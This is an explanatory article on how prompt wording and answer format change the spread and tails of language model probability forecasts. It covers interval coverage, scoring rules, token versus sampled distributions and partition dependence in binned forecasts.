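# How prompts change the spread and tails of language model probability forecasts

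## What a model's forecast distribution is and how to measure its spread and tails

A probability forecast lists the values that an unknown quantity might take and how likely each one is. When a user describes the quantity in a prompt, a large language model can give such a forecast as a range, a list of percentiles or a table of probabilities. The wording of the prompt can change how wide or lopsided the forecast is and how much probability it puts on extreme values, even when the middle of the forecast stays the same.

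*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of numerical forecasting, reproduces a reply from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a plain request for a forecast of Montreal's population in 2027. The model gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, which the prompt had not requested. In an invented second reply, to a user who asks for a median and a 90% prediction interval, the model gives the same 4.76 million with a range of 4.3 to 5.3 million. Someone who compared only the central estimates would conclude that the wording made no difference, but it would matter to a transport planner who wants to know whether the region could pass five million, because only the second range includes that figure. It is also unclear how much the two replies disagree, since "plausible" has no stated probability. The narrower range could reflect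 a more confident forecast, or it could be a 60% interval from the same forecast.

### Stated, run-to-run and token distributions

People use the phrase "the model's distribution" for three different objects.

The *stated distribution* is what the model writes in a single answer. The main prompt in QuantSightBench asks for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a forecasting system that elicits seven quantiles and reads a median and central 50%, 80% and 90% intervals from them. A quantile is the value with a given share of the probability below it, so q90 has 90% below it.

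The *run-to-run distribution* is the collection of answers a model gives when it is sent the same prompt many times. Models pick each piece of text at random from weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how much the weights matter. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely option. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) drew 100 samples of the next value in a series of numbers from Llama-2-7B, an old open model, and measured spread as the samples' interquartile range divided by their median. They also trained small networks to predict the quantiles of those samples from the model's internal state before it had written a digit. The predicted ranges closely matched the sampled ones, so for such short numeric answers the run-to-run spread seems to be largely determined before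 the model starts writing the number.

The *token distribution* is the set of probabilities a model assigns to every token that could come next, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the simplest and most common baseline for measuring a model's uncertainty. It works directly when the answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For numbers that take several tokens, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens. For example, the probability of a value from 1.0 up to 1.1 is the probability of "1", times that of a decimal point after "1", times that of "0" after "1.". Dividing the result by the width of the bin, here 0.1, gives a density.

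*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) points out that when a model writes numbers digit by digit, the probability of a leading "1" is not the probability of the number 1, because it also includes numbers such as 10 and 100. Requeima and colleagues avoid this problem by putting an end marker after every number in the prompt.

When a model replies with a bare number at temperature 1, the run-to-run and token distributions should agree given enough runs, because each run is a draw from the token probabilities. Requeima and colleagues found a close match. The agreement fails once the model writes something before the number, such as a page of reasoning. The digit probabilities then describe the model's uncertainty *given that page*, and another run may produce a different page and a different number. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, saw a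 version of this when models filled in the values of an unknown function. They measured token-level uncertainty as the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens, and run-to-run uncertainty as the variance of repeated answers at temperature 1. When a model predicted many points in one reply, each value depended on the ones before it, so the reply could have low token-level uncertainty and still change on the next run.

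### Why a wide distribution can sit beside a narrow one

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to draw one outcome from a 70/30 split between A and B. It answered A every time, though when asked once to describe the distribution, it wrote 70% and 30%. The token probabilities were also concentrated on one answer. On some of the paper's target distributions, the favourite answer led the runner-up by more than 14 units of natural log probability, or odds of over a million to one. Recovering a 70/30 split from a gap that large would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

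Jang and colleagues trace much of this to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every stage, the distance between samples and target grew at each step, from 0.24 before instruction tuning to 0.44 at the end, where 0 is a perfect match. In the Qwen family, more training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect.

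Unlike those tasks, a forecast has no known target, but the same logic applies. A model that must give one number gives the one it favours, which is usually somewhere in the middle, so repeated answers cluster together however much uncertainty the model would report if prompted. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chiefs of particular companies and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, three times for each of 6,075 cases. About 96% of the variance lay between cases, and their figures imply a standard deviation of roughly three points between repeated calls on one case. This measures how repeatable the model's answers are, but is a poor guide to how far its score might be from the real executive's answer.

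The mismatch can also go in the opposite direction. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked for a flip. The model put a next-token probability of 0.678 on heads. Repeated sampling would therefore give heads about two times in three instead of once in 200, which makes it a risky way to study rare events. Larger untrained models did no better in their tests.

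A model can usually convey uncertainty better by stating a distribution than by producing samples. *BehaviorBench* (2026) supports this for survey-like tasks. Most general-purpose models described the distribution of human answers more accurately than their samples reproduced it, although models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to be more accurate when sampled.

A single stated answer is also noisy, especially in the tails. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to spread probability over 300 US airports as a traveller's destination. For departures from Indianapolis, one answer gave non-zero probability to 19 airports, while 20 answers together covered 32. The five most likely destinations stabilised quickly as answers were added, and most of the remaining variation was among the unlikely ones. The study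 measured preferences over named options, but forecast tails taken from a single reply are probably noisy in a similar way.

### Splitting the variance

Stated spread and run-to-run spread add up in a simple way. Suppose a model gives K answers, each a full distribution with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and someone averages the K distributions with equal weight. Writing μ̄ for the average of the means, the variance of the combined distribution is

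total variance = (1/K) Σ σₖ² + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

The left-hand term is the average variance within answers, and the right-hand term is the variance between them. This identity is called the law of total variance, and *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (2026) uses it to explain the width of prediction intervals. Economists have long separated the same two parts in surveys of human forecasters, calling them individual uncertainty and disagreement. Vansteenberghe's *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) traces the practice to Zarnowitz and Lambros in 1987.

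For example, three runs might give forecasts with means of 90, 100 and 110, each with a standard deviation of 20. The variance within answers is 400 and the variance between them is about 67, so the total is about 467, for a standard deviation of 21.6. Someone who asked three times for a bare number would see only the variance between answers and would estimate the standard deviation at about 8.

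K can be the number of wordings instead of the number of runs. The between-answers term then measures how far the wording moves the centre. A wording that changes only the width affects only the σₖ², so comparing medians across prompts cannot detect it.

The identity requires means and variances, which can't be calculated from a median and two bounds without assuming a shape for the distribution. It also covers only variance, so it doesn't capture the skew that averaging can create. For example, averaging two symmetric forecasts, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 40, gives a distribution strongly skewed to the right.

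### Yes/no events

For a yes/no event, the model outputs one probability, p, which fully determines the forecast distribution. The variance is p(1 − p), so a forecaster cannot widen the forecast while keeping p at 30%. People use "spread" here to mean either how much p varies across runs or a stated range for p, such as 20% to 40%. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) goes beyond a range by modelling p itself as a distribution, and reports the mean.

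For a single event, the combined forecast depends only on the mean of the probabilities from each run. If one run gives 10% and another 50%, the average variance within answers is 0.17 and the variance between them is 0.04. These sum to 0.21, the same variance as a steady 30% forecast. The range across runs can still indicate how far to trust a single run, or how much new evidence might move the forecast.

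Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, for the same probabilities five times. The answers varied most for events with probabilities near the middle of the scale and least for those near 0 and 1, as human judgments do. Those models are now old, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites later measurements of token probabilities that show the same pattern. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since answers that average 2% can't fall more than 2 percentage points below that average.

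The pattern has exceptions that summary figures can hide. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four recent models whether large cancer trials would run to completion, and repeated the question for 150 of the trials until each had six answers. The median standard deviation across runs was about 2 percentage points for every model. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of all 675 trials, and its answers switched between 0 and 100 from run to run on 21% of the repeated trials.

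Since a yes/no event has no extreme values, studying the tails means studying how a model handles probabilities close to 0 and 1. Percentage points understate differences in this range. A move from 1% to 0.1% is less than one point, but it makes the event ten times less likely. In log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), that move is 2.3 units, slightly more than the move from 50% to 90%. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log odds, so Fezzi had to change such forecasts to 0.5% and 99.5% before recalibrating them on that scale.

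### Measures of spread, skew and tails

The examples below use two made-up forecasts. Both are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Lognormal distributions suit positive quantities that grow by multiplication, such as prices or case counts. Both forecasts have a median of 100, but the narrow one has a 90% interval of 50 to 200 and the wide one has a 90% interval of 25 to 400.

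On the log scale, the ends of a 90% interval lie 1.645 standard deviations from the median. The narrow forecast therefore has a log standard deviation, s, of ln 2/1.645 = 0.42, and the wide one has ln 4/1.645 = 0.84. A value of 500 lies ln 5 = 1.61 above the median, which is 3.8 standard deviations for the narrow forecast and 1.9 for the wide one. The probability of a value above 500 is therefore about 0.007% under the narrow forecast and 2.8% under the wide one, so doubling the log width makes that outcome roughly 400 times as likely. The mean of a lognormal is its median times exp(s²/2), which gives about 109 for the narrow forecast and 143 for the wide one. Someone who budgets on expected cost would set aside about 30% more under the wide forecast, even though the median is the same.

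| Measure | Formula | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | square root of Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² | 48 | 145 |
| Interquartile range | q75 − q25 | 58 | 120 |
| Log width of the 90% interval | ln(upper/lower) | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Quantile skew | (q90 + q10 − 2·q50)/(q90 − q10) | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Tail mass above 500 | P(X > 500) | 0.007% | 2.8% |

In the formula for the standard deviation, pᵢ is the probability of the value xᵢ and μ is the mean. For a continuous forecast, an integral replaces the sum.

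**Standard deviation** has the advantage of using the whole distribution, but models rarely state all of it, so the result can depend on assumptions about the rest. For example, a model might put 90% on inflation of about 2% and 10% in an open bin labelled "above 5%". Vansteenberghe, working with the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, closes the top bin at 10.62%, the highest rate in the sample. With that limit, and the bin's probability placed at its midpoint, the standard deviation is 1.7 points. Closing the bin at 6% instead reduces it to about 1 point.

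Standard deviation also tends to change with the centre of the distribution. In that survey, the distance of the average inflation forecast from the 2% target accounts for about 70% of the variation in average stated variance, nearly all of it from forecasts above the target. If a new wording raises both the median and the standard deviation, the model has not necessarily become less sure.

Calculating the **interquartile range** requires no assumptions about the tails because it ignores them. Two forecasts can therefore have the same quartiles but give very different probabilities to extreme outcomes. Dividing the range by the median, as Piskorz and colleagues do, makes questions on different scales comparable, but the result is unreliable when the median is near zero.

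**Log width** measures an interval by the ratio of its endpoints, so 50 to 200 and 5 to 20 count as equally wide. It doesn't work for quantities that can be zero or negative. It also depends on the confidence level, so comparing an 80% interval with a 90% one will show a difference in spread even when the underlying distributions are the same.

**Quantile skew** runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a symmetric forecast and positive values for a longer upper side. It uses no quantiles beyond q10 and q90, so it can miss a long thin tail. It also depends on the scale, since both lognormals have positive skew in ordinary units but are symmetric in logs.

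**Tail mass**, the probability beyond a threshold, is useful to a risk manager if someone fixes the threshold before seeing the forecasts. Most answers give little information about it. A model that writes "90% interval, 50 to 200" has put 5% above 200 but hasn't specified how much of that lies above 500. The lognormal curve gives 0.007% above 500, but any figure from 0 to 5% would fit the same reply. When a threshold matters, it is safer for the prompt to ask for the probability beyond it directly. Some papers use the term differently. Huang and colleagues, for example, use it for the probability outside the five most likely options.

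The remaining measures need the outcome. **Coverage** is the share of questions on which the true value y falls between the lower bound l and the upper bound u:

coverage = (number of questions with l ≤ y ≤ u)/(number of questions)

Calibrated 90% intervals should cover about 90% of outcomes, but every model Qin and Andriushchenko tested fell short of that. Coverage can't be used to evaluate a single forecast, and it counts a near miss the same as a large one. It is also easy to game, since an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the outcome.

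The **interval score** closes that loophole by charging for width. For an interval at confidence level 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

with the distance set to zero when y is inside. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest bounds. At 90% confidence α is 0.1, so each unit of miss costs 20. If the truth is 120, the narrow forecast scores 150 and the wide one 375. If the truth is 500, they score 6,150 and 2,375. On the upper side the wide forecast starts to win once the outcome passes about 211.

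Raw scores carry the units of the question, so a forecast of national debt would swamp a forecast of goals in a match. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before scoring, which works for positive quantities. Another gap is that the score does not change wherever the truth lands inside the interval, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out. They set out a weighted interval score that combines several intervals with the error of the median m:

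weighted interval score = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score at level αₖ)]/(K + ½)

where K is now the number of intervals.

Even this version can measure tails poorly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, is better for the forecast centred on 60, because its heavier tail gave 190 slightly more probability. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, is 87.8 for the forecast centred on 80 and 103.9 for the other, because the first forecast's quantiles lie closer to 190. A change of wording that fattens the tails could therefore improve one score and worsen the other.

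## Choosing the answer format and the confidence level

A user who wants a distribution from a model can ask for one interval, a set of quantiles, probabilities for a list of bins, or a few weighted estimates. The user can also build a distribution from repeated answers or token probabilities, without asking the model about uncertainty. These formats reveal different parts of the tails, and two of them can give different distributions for the same question.

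| Format | What the user gets | Main weakness in the tails |
|---|---|---|
| Interval at a stated level | Two bounds, easy to check against outcomes | No information about shape beyond the bounds |
| Several quantiles | A rough shape, including skew | Nothing beyond the outermost quantile |
| Named curve with parameters | A complete distribution | The choice of curve fixes the tails |
| Bins | The probability of ranges the user cares about | The choice of bins may change the answer |
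| Weighted list of estimates | A few values and their weights | Nothing outside the listed values |
| Repeated sampling | The run-to-run distribution | Often far too narrow, and rare values need many runs |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for many answers from one call | Often unavailable, and sensitive to the preceding text |

### What speaks for each format

An interval is the simplest format to request and score, which is why Qin and Andriushchenko chose intervals over full distributions for their benchmark. But two bounds leave most of the distribution's shape unspecified, so quantiles are better for anyone who cares about skew or extremes. Going from three quantiles to seven adds only a few tokens to the answer. A model can write a q95 below its q90, so the user should check that the quantiles are in order.

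A model can also name a curve and give its parameters, which provides a probability for every threshold. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) used this format in *OpenEstimate* for 178 statistics they calculated from datasets on jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of US adults with a particular set of conditions. The models always chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution. The tail probabilities depend heavily on that choice. Suppose a model puts the median at 100 and the 95th percentile at 150. A normal curve with those values has a 0.05% chance of exceeding 200, while a lognormal curve has a 0.25% chance.

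The models' estimates in that study were only moderately informative. The central estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate made from five real data points for 37% of the jobs statistics, 51% of the finance ones and 74% of the health ones. Across the models, stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, so a narrow curve was not a reliable sign of a good estimate. The study didn't test forecasts of future values, because all the statistics described existing data.

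Repeated sampling needs no special wording, but it gives coarse probability estimates. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), a study of survey answers, built one distribution by asking for probabilities three times and averaging them, and another by asking for a single answer five times. With five answers, the smallest nonzero probability an option can receive is 20%. Even 100 runs would miss a 1% outcome about 37% of the time, assuming the model samples at the right rates.

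Models often don't vary their answers to match a given probability. GPT-4o always gave the favourite answer in the tests described earlier, and other models behave similarly. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models by telling them to answer "1" with a given probability. As the requested probability rose, the share of "1" answers jumped in a step instead of rising gradually. Asking for many answers in one reply did not fix this. The first answer still followed the step, and the later ones zigzagged as if to compensate for those before them, so they were not independent draws.

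Token probabilities don't require repeated calls and can put a number on very unlikely answers, but they can be hard to obtain. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, could get enough of them from only one of their three commercial models. Huang and colleagues judged both token probabilities and repeated sampling infeasible at the scale of their airport study, so they asked for stated distributions instead. They argued that stated distributions were good enough for measuring how reproducible the answers were, which is a weaker requirement than matching reality. Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites some evidence on matching reality from Meister and colleagues, who found that distributions of survey opinion that models stated in words were closer to the real population than distributions read from token probabilities.

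*LEAP* (2026) describes a different method, where the language model never writes the forecast. The starting distribution comes from historical data if a reliable series exists, and otherwise from a call to the model with no evidence in the prompt. The model then assesses each piece of evidence in a separate call, without seeing the other pieces or the running total, and a conventional probabilistic model combines the assessments. This stops one piece of evidence from affecting how the model assesses another. But the final spread depends partly on how the designer converts an assessment such as "strong evidence" into a number.

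For most numerical forecasts, asking for a median and several quantiles seems a sensible default, with a separate question about any threshold that matters. The reasons for this default are mostly practical, since much of the evidence on formats comes from surveys and estimation problems.

### What the words "90%" do

Qin and Andriushchenko offer the most direct evidence on intervals for real forecasts. Their 1,000 questions came from news articles and had numerical answers, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit, that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, each model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before writing its 90% interval.

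None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. Gemini's intervals missed about twice as often as they should have, and DeepSeek's nearly four times as often. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than their predecessors, and more advanced models than all 11 now exist, so current models may come closer to 90%.

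Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote fairly wide intervals but still covered only 68% of outcomes, which suggests that many of the intervals were in the wrong place. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Interval widths were somewhat informative, because every model tended to write relatively wider intervals when its midpoint was further from the truth. That is more encouraging than the weak link between confidence and accuracy that Renda and colleagues found, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

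To see what the requested level contributed, Qin and Andriushchenko removed it from the prompt for two models:

| Model | Level in prompt | Coverage | Interval score, log scale (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% | 7.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 68.2% | 11.44 |
| Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73.6% | 7.00 |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 67.0% | 10.71 |

Coverage fell by about seven points in both cases. Part of the drop is expected when a model can choose its own confidence level, because it may give a 70% range, which should be narrower than a 90% range. GPT-5.4's 68% coverage is therefore not evidence of overconfidence by itself.

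The researchers attribute the drop to narrower intervals. The published comparison gives coverage and scores but not widths or medians, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the spread or the centre. Reasoning effort can also move coverage by about as much as the missing label did. In a separate test that gave models background facts but no search tool, turning Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high raised coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, though the same change made little difference for GPT-5.1. Supplying background facts or news also tended to help, which a later section covers.

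GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also answered at requested levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. All three wrote wider intervals when the level rose, but not wide enough, and the gap between requested and actual coverage grew. If a model's errors followed a bell curve and its intervals were always 70% of the proper width, it would cover about 63% of outcomes at a requested 80%, 75% at 90% and 83% at 95%, so the gap would shrink from 17 points to 12. The growing gap suggests that the models have particular trouble with the tails.

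Users should always state the confidence level, but they shouldn't treat the ends of a model's 95% interval as its true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

### Why a 99% interval might cover only 65%

The problem is more extreme in FermiEval, the benchmark that Epstein and colleagues built from Science Olympiad questions. These "Fermi questions" ask for a rough estimate from general knowledge, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answer is given as a power of ten, in this case 13, or roughly ten trillion. Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model on 500 questions. The results may not carry over to current models making forecasts, because all three were small, cheap models in 2025 and the questions had known answers.

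Intervals labelled 99% contained the true answer only about 65% of the time on average. Coverage hardly changed with the requested confidence level. GPT-4o-mini's intervals covered 63% of answers at a requested 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If its intervals had been too narrow by a constant factor, with bell-curve errors, coverage would have risen from 63% at the 90% level to about 84% at the 99% level.

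The interval scores show a similar pattern. Moving from 90% to 95% doubles the penalty for each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval. GPT-4o-mini's score also doubled, from 27.9 to 55.6, as one would expect if it had written much the same intervals under both labels.

Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with the "perception tunnel" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model could infer a full distribution F from the information it has, but each answer uses only a continuous slice of F, containing a share β of the probability, as if it were the whole distribution. The slice's starting point, I, varies randomly from answer to answer between 0 and 1 − β.

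Asked for an interval at level 1 − α, the model cuts α/2 from each end of the slice. In terms of the full distribution, its bounds are therefore

lower bound = the quantile of F at I + βα/2

upper bound = the quantile of F at I + β(1 − α/2)

Subtracting one position from the other gives the probability between them. If F itself is well calibrated, this is also the coverage:

coverage = β × (1 − α)

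With β = 0.65, requests for 90%, 95% and 99% would produce coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4%, and coverage could not exceed 65% at any requested level. With 500 questions, each measured coverage has a standard error of about two percentage points, so GPT-4o-mini's results are broadly consistent with these predictions. The formula also implies that the gap between requested and actual coverage grows with the requested level, as in QuantSightBench.

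The hypothesis's prediction about repeated answers is easier to test. If the slice moves from run to run, the two bounds should move together, so a run with an unusually high lower bound should also have an unusually high upper bound. It should also be possible to recover the missing tails by asking many times and taking the α/2 quantile of the lower bounds and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper bounds (the 5th and 95th percentiles for a 90% interval). This works because the α/2 quantile of I is (1 − β)α/2, and adding βα/2 gives α/2 for any value of β. Epstein and colleagues report that a quantile adjustment does reduce overconfidence at high confidence levels. They also brought coverage close to its target with conformal correction, but conformal correction works whatever the cause of the shortfall, so that result can't support the hypothesis.

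The plateau may have another explanation, which is that the models learned to write a range of conventional width and label it with whatever confidence level the prompt requests. Coverage would then be completely flat, which fits GPT-4o-mini at least as well as the slight rise that truncation predicts. Repeating the question would distinguish the two explanations, because a fixed habit would produce nearly the same interval each time, and combining the runs would recover little of the tail.

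It is also possible that the models were badly wrong on about a third of the questions. Misreading a question or making a mistake in a long calculation can put an estimate off by a factor of a thousand, and no reasonable interval around that estimate would contain the true answer. The scores give this explanation some support. Even if GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals spanned five orders of magnitude on average, its score implies that the answers it missed were, on average, about three orders of magnitude outside them. A few enormous misses could account for that average, though, since the true answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

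Token probabilities are the best evidence that the model had a wider distribution available. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with only an integer and read the probabilities of its first token. They added the most likely integers to a set until their total probability passed the requested confidence level, then used the range from the smallest to the largest as the interval. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. So on many questions where the stated interval missed the true answer, the token distribution still gave that answer some weight, which suggests the model had some information about it.

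The token method had higher coverage than the stated intervals, but its interval score at the 90% level was worse, 33.3 against 27.9. Its score was better only at 95% and 99%. When the target was 99%, its coverage reached only 90%, possibly because the interface returned just the 20 most likely tokens and so cut off part of the tail.

Truncation therefore describes coverage in FermiEval well, but the evidence that it is the mechanism is still weak. A habit of writing conventional ranges is just as plausible an explanation until someone tests whether the bounds move together.

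### Asking for weighted estimates

A list of weighted estimates looks like a compromise between a single number and a full distribution. In human judgment, averaging several estimates from the same person can improve accuracy. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether language models benefit in the same way.

In one example, a prompt described a keen birdwatcher and asked OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol how likely it was that he both drove a long-haul truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for one probability, the model answered 2%. When asked for five with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, so the list hardly changes the forecast for this yes/no event, though it gives some idea of how firm the 2% is.

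The main experiment on weights used four models, among them Qwen3-8B and a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They solved problems whose correct probabilities can be calculated. In the updating problems, the model had to revise a probability after seeing evidence. In the mixture problems, it had to combine the success rates of two groups. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| What the prompt requested | Updating problems | Mixture problems |
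|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| A short calculation, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Adding the request for weights raised the error by 2.75 points (95% interval 1.75 to 3.79) on the updating problems and by 2.05 points (95% interval 0.48 to 4.17) on the mixture problems. It also added 3.88 points to the gap between answers to two versions of the same mixture problem, one describing successes and the other failures.

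Jhang then took the replies that included weights and averaged their estimates equally. Each of the three measures changed by less than 0.07 points, so the arithmetic of weighting can't explain the extra error. The request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves, although the experiment doesn't show how. Writing weights may have interfered with the models' calculation, since a prompt that told them to work through the arithmetic nearly eliminated errors.

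Weights can affect accuracy, so a user who has asked a model for them should normally use them. In an earlier development test on similar updating problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error was 0.88 points when its estimates were weighted and 5.89 when the same estimates were averaged equally. A strong model that has calculated the answer may put most of the weight on it and fill the remaining lines with less likely values. An equal average would then move the result towards those values.

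Most of the table's large advantage for lists over single numbers on mixture problems came from one model, Gemma 4, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Depending on which model is left out, the average effect ranges from a 10.2-point improvement to a 2.8-point deterioration. A model may also fail to produce a proper list. In another test, Nemotron collapsed its list into a single line in 55 of 70 replies. Asking for a point estimate first, then five estimates in ascending order, reduced this to 5 of 70.

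These results all concern the central estimate, so they don't establish whether the spread of a five-item list matches the model's actual errors. Jhang treats an analysis of that spread as exploratory. There is little reason to expect the tails of such a list to be informative, because the highest of five estimates is only the highest value the model wrote down, whereas each quantile corresponds to a stated probability.

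### Which distribution is the real one?

Different answer formats can give inconsistent distributions for the same model. GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals and token probabilities disagreed on the Fermi questions, and other comparisons have found similar inconsistencies. The evidence doesn't support the idea that a model has one internal distribution that each format reveals more or less faithfully.

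In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) compared the distributions GPT-3.5-turbo stated for the coefficients of a linear model with those its predictions implied. Each coefficient describes how strongly a feature, such as a medical measurement, predicts an illness. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient, using 100 rewordings of the task, and combined the answers. Then they asked it to act as a linear predictor on 25 made-up cases at a time, and calculated which coefficients would have produced its answers. Repeating this gave a second distribution for each coefficient.

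The two sets differed by 0.15 to 0.39 on five medical datasets, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the maximum difference). The coefficients implied by the predictions often centred near zero, as if the features were barely informative. Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo had relevant knowledge but failed to use it in its predictions. If so, asking directly for a distribution recovered more of that knowledge. The size of the mismatch may be different for newer models and for forecasts of future events, since GPT-3.5-turbo is a very old model and these were beliefs about coefficients.

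Another approach infers the distribution from a chain of predictions. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it in a new prompt, and repeated the process for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. If each answer is a random draw from a correct Bayesian update, the predictions eventually settle into the distribution of lifespans that the model assumes before it learns anything about the man.

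The method produced plausible distributions for everyday quantities, and Zhu and Griffiths also applied it to speculative events such as the arrival of superhuman AI. But its results are reliable only to the extent that the model updates in a Bayesian way. When Capstick and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo, the updates looked roughly Bayesian on a diabetes dataset but not on a heart disease dataset. A chain of predictions is therefore another way to elicit a distribution, with its own assumptions, rather than a neutral check on the distribution the model states.

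Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the probability of each answer's tokens after different introductory text. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked the model for its confidence. Compared with how often the answers were right, the models looked underconfident in most of the measurements with the bare question and overconfident in all of those with the original prompt.

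Besides the general rise, the prompt changed how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The confidence that models stated in words was higher for the correct answer 70% of the time. A researcher could therefore conclude that either method was better, depending on whether they measured token probabilities after the bare question or the original prompt. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and even two prompts that both omitted any request for confidence could lead to different conclusions. The study shows that changing the surrounding text can change a model's measured confidence while its answer stays the same, but it used factual questions, so it doesn't show how much the spread of a numerical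 forecast would change.

The internal and sampled distributions sometimes agree. Piskorz and colleagues could predict the spread of Llama-2-7B's samples from its internal state when the model was only continuing a series of numbers. Prompts that ask a model to describe its uncertainty, reason about it or play the part of a predictor each set a somewhat different task. It therefore makes more sense to choose the format that the final application will use and check it against outcomes than to look for one true underlying distribution.

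### How the choice of bins can move the tails

Bins carry a risk that is well known from human forecasters. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities drift towards an equal share for each option. They call this partition dependence, because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided into options. They suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

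The wording of a question can subtly change how it divides the possibilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Wording that invites a comparison between "hotter" and "not hotter" suggests a starting probability of one half, while wording that brings all seven days to mind suggests one seventh.

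A simple formula shows what this does to a tail. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a linear combination of the support for an event and a belief that all the options are equally likely. With n bins, one version is

reported probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × underlying belief

where λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance that costs will exceed a threshold, and λ is 0.2. With four bins, one of them above the threshold, the reported tail is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%. If someone splits the top bin into three, there are six bins, and half of them lie above the threshold. The reported tail becomes 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. The forecaster's belief hasn't changed, but the distribution has a much heavier tail.

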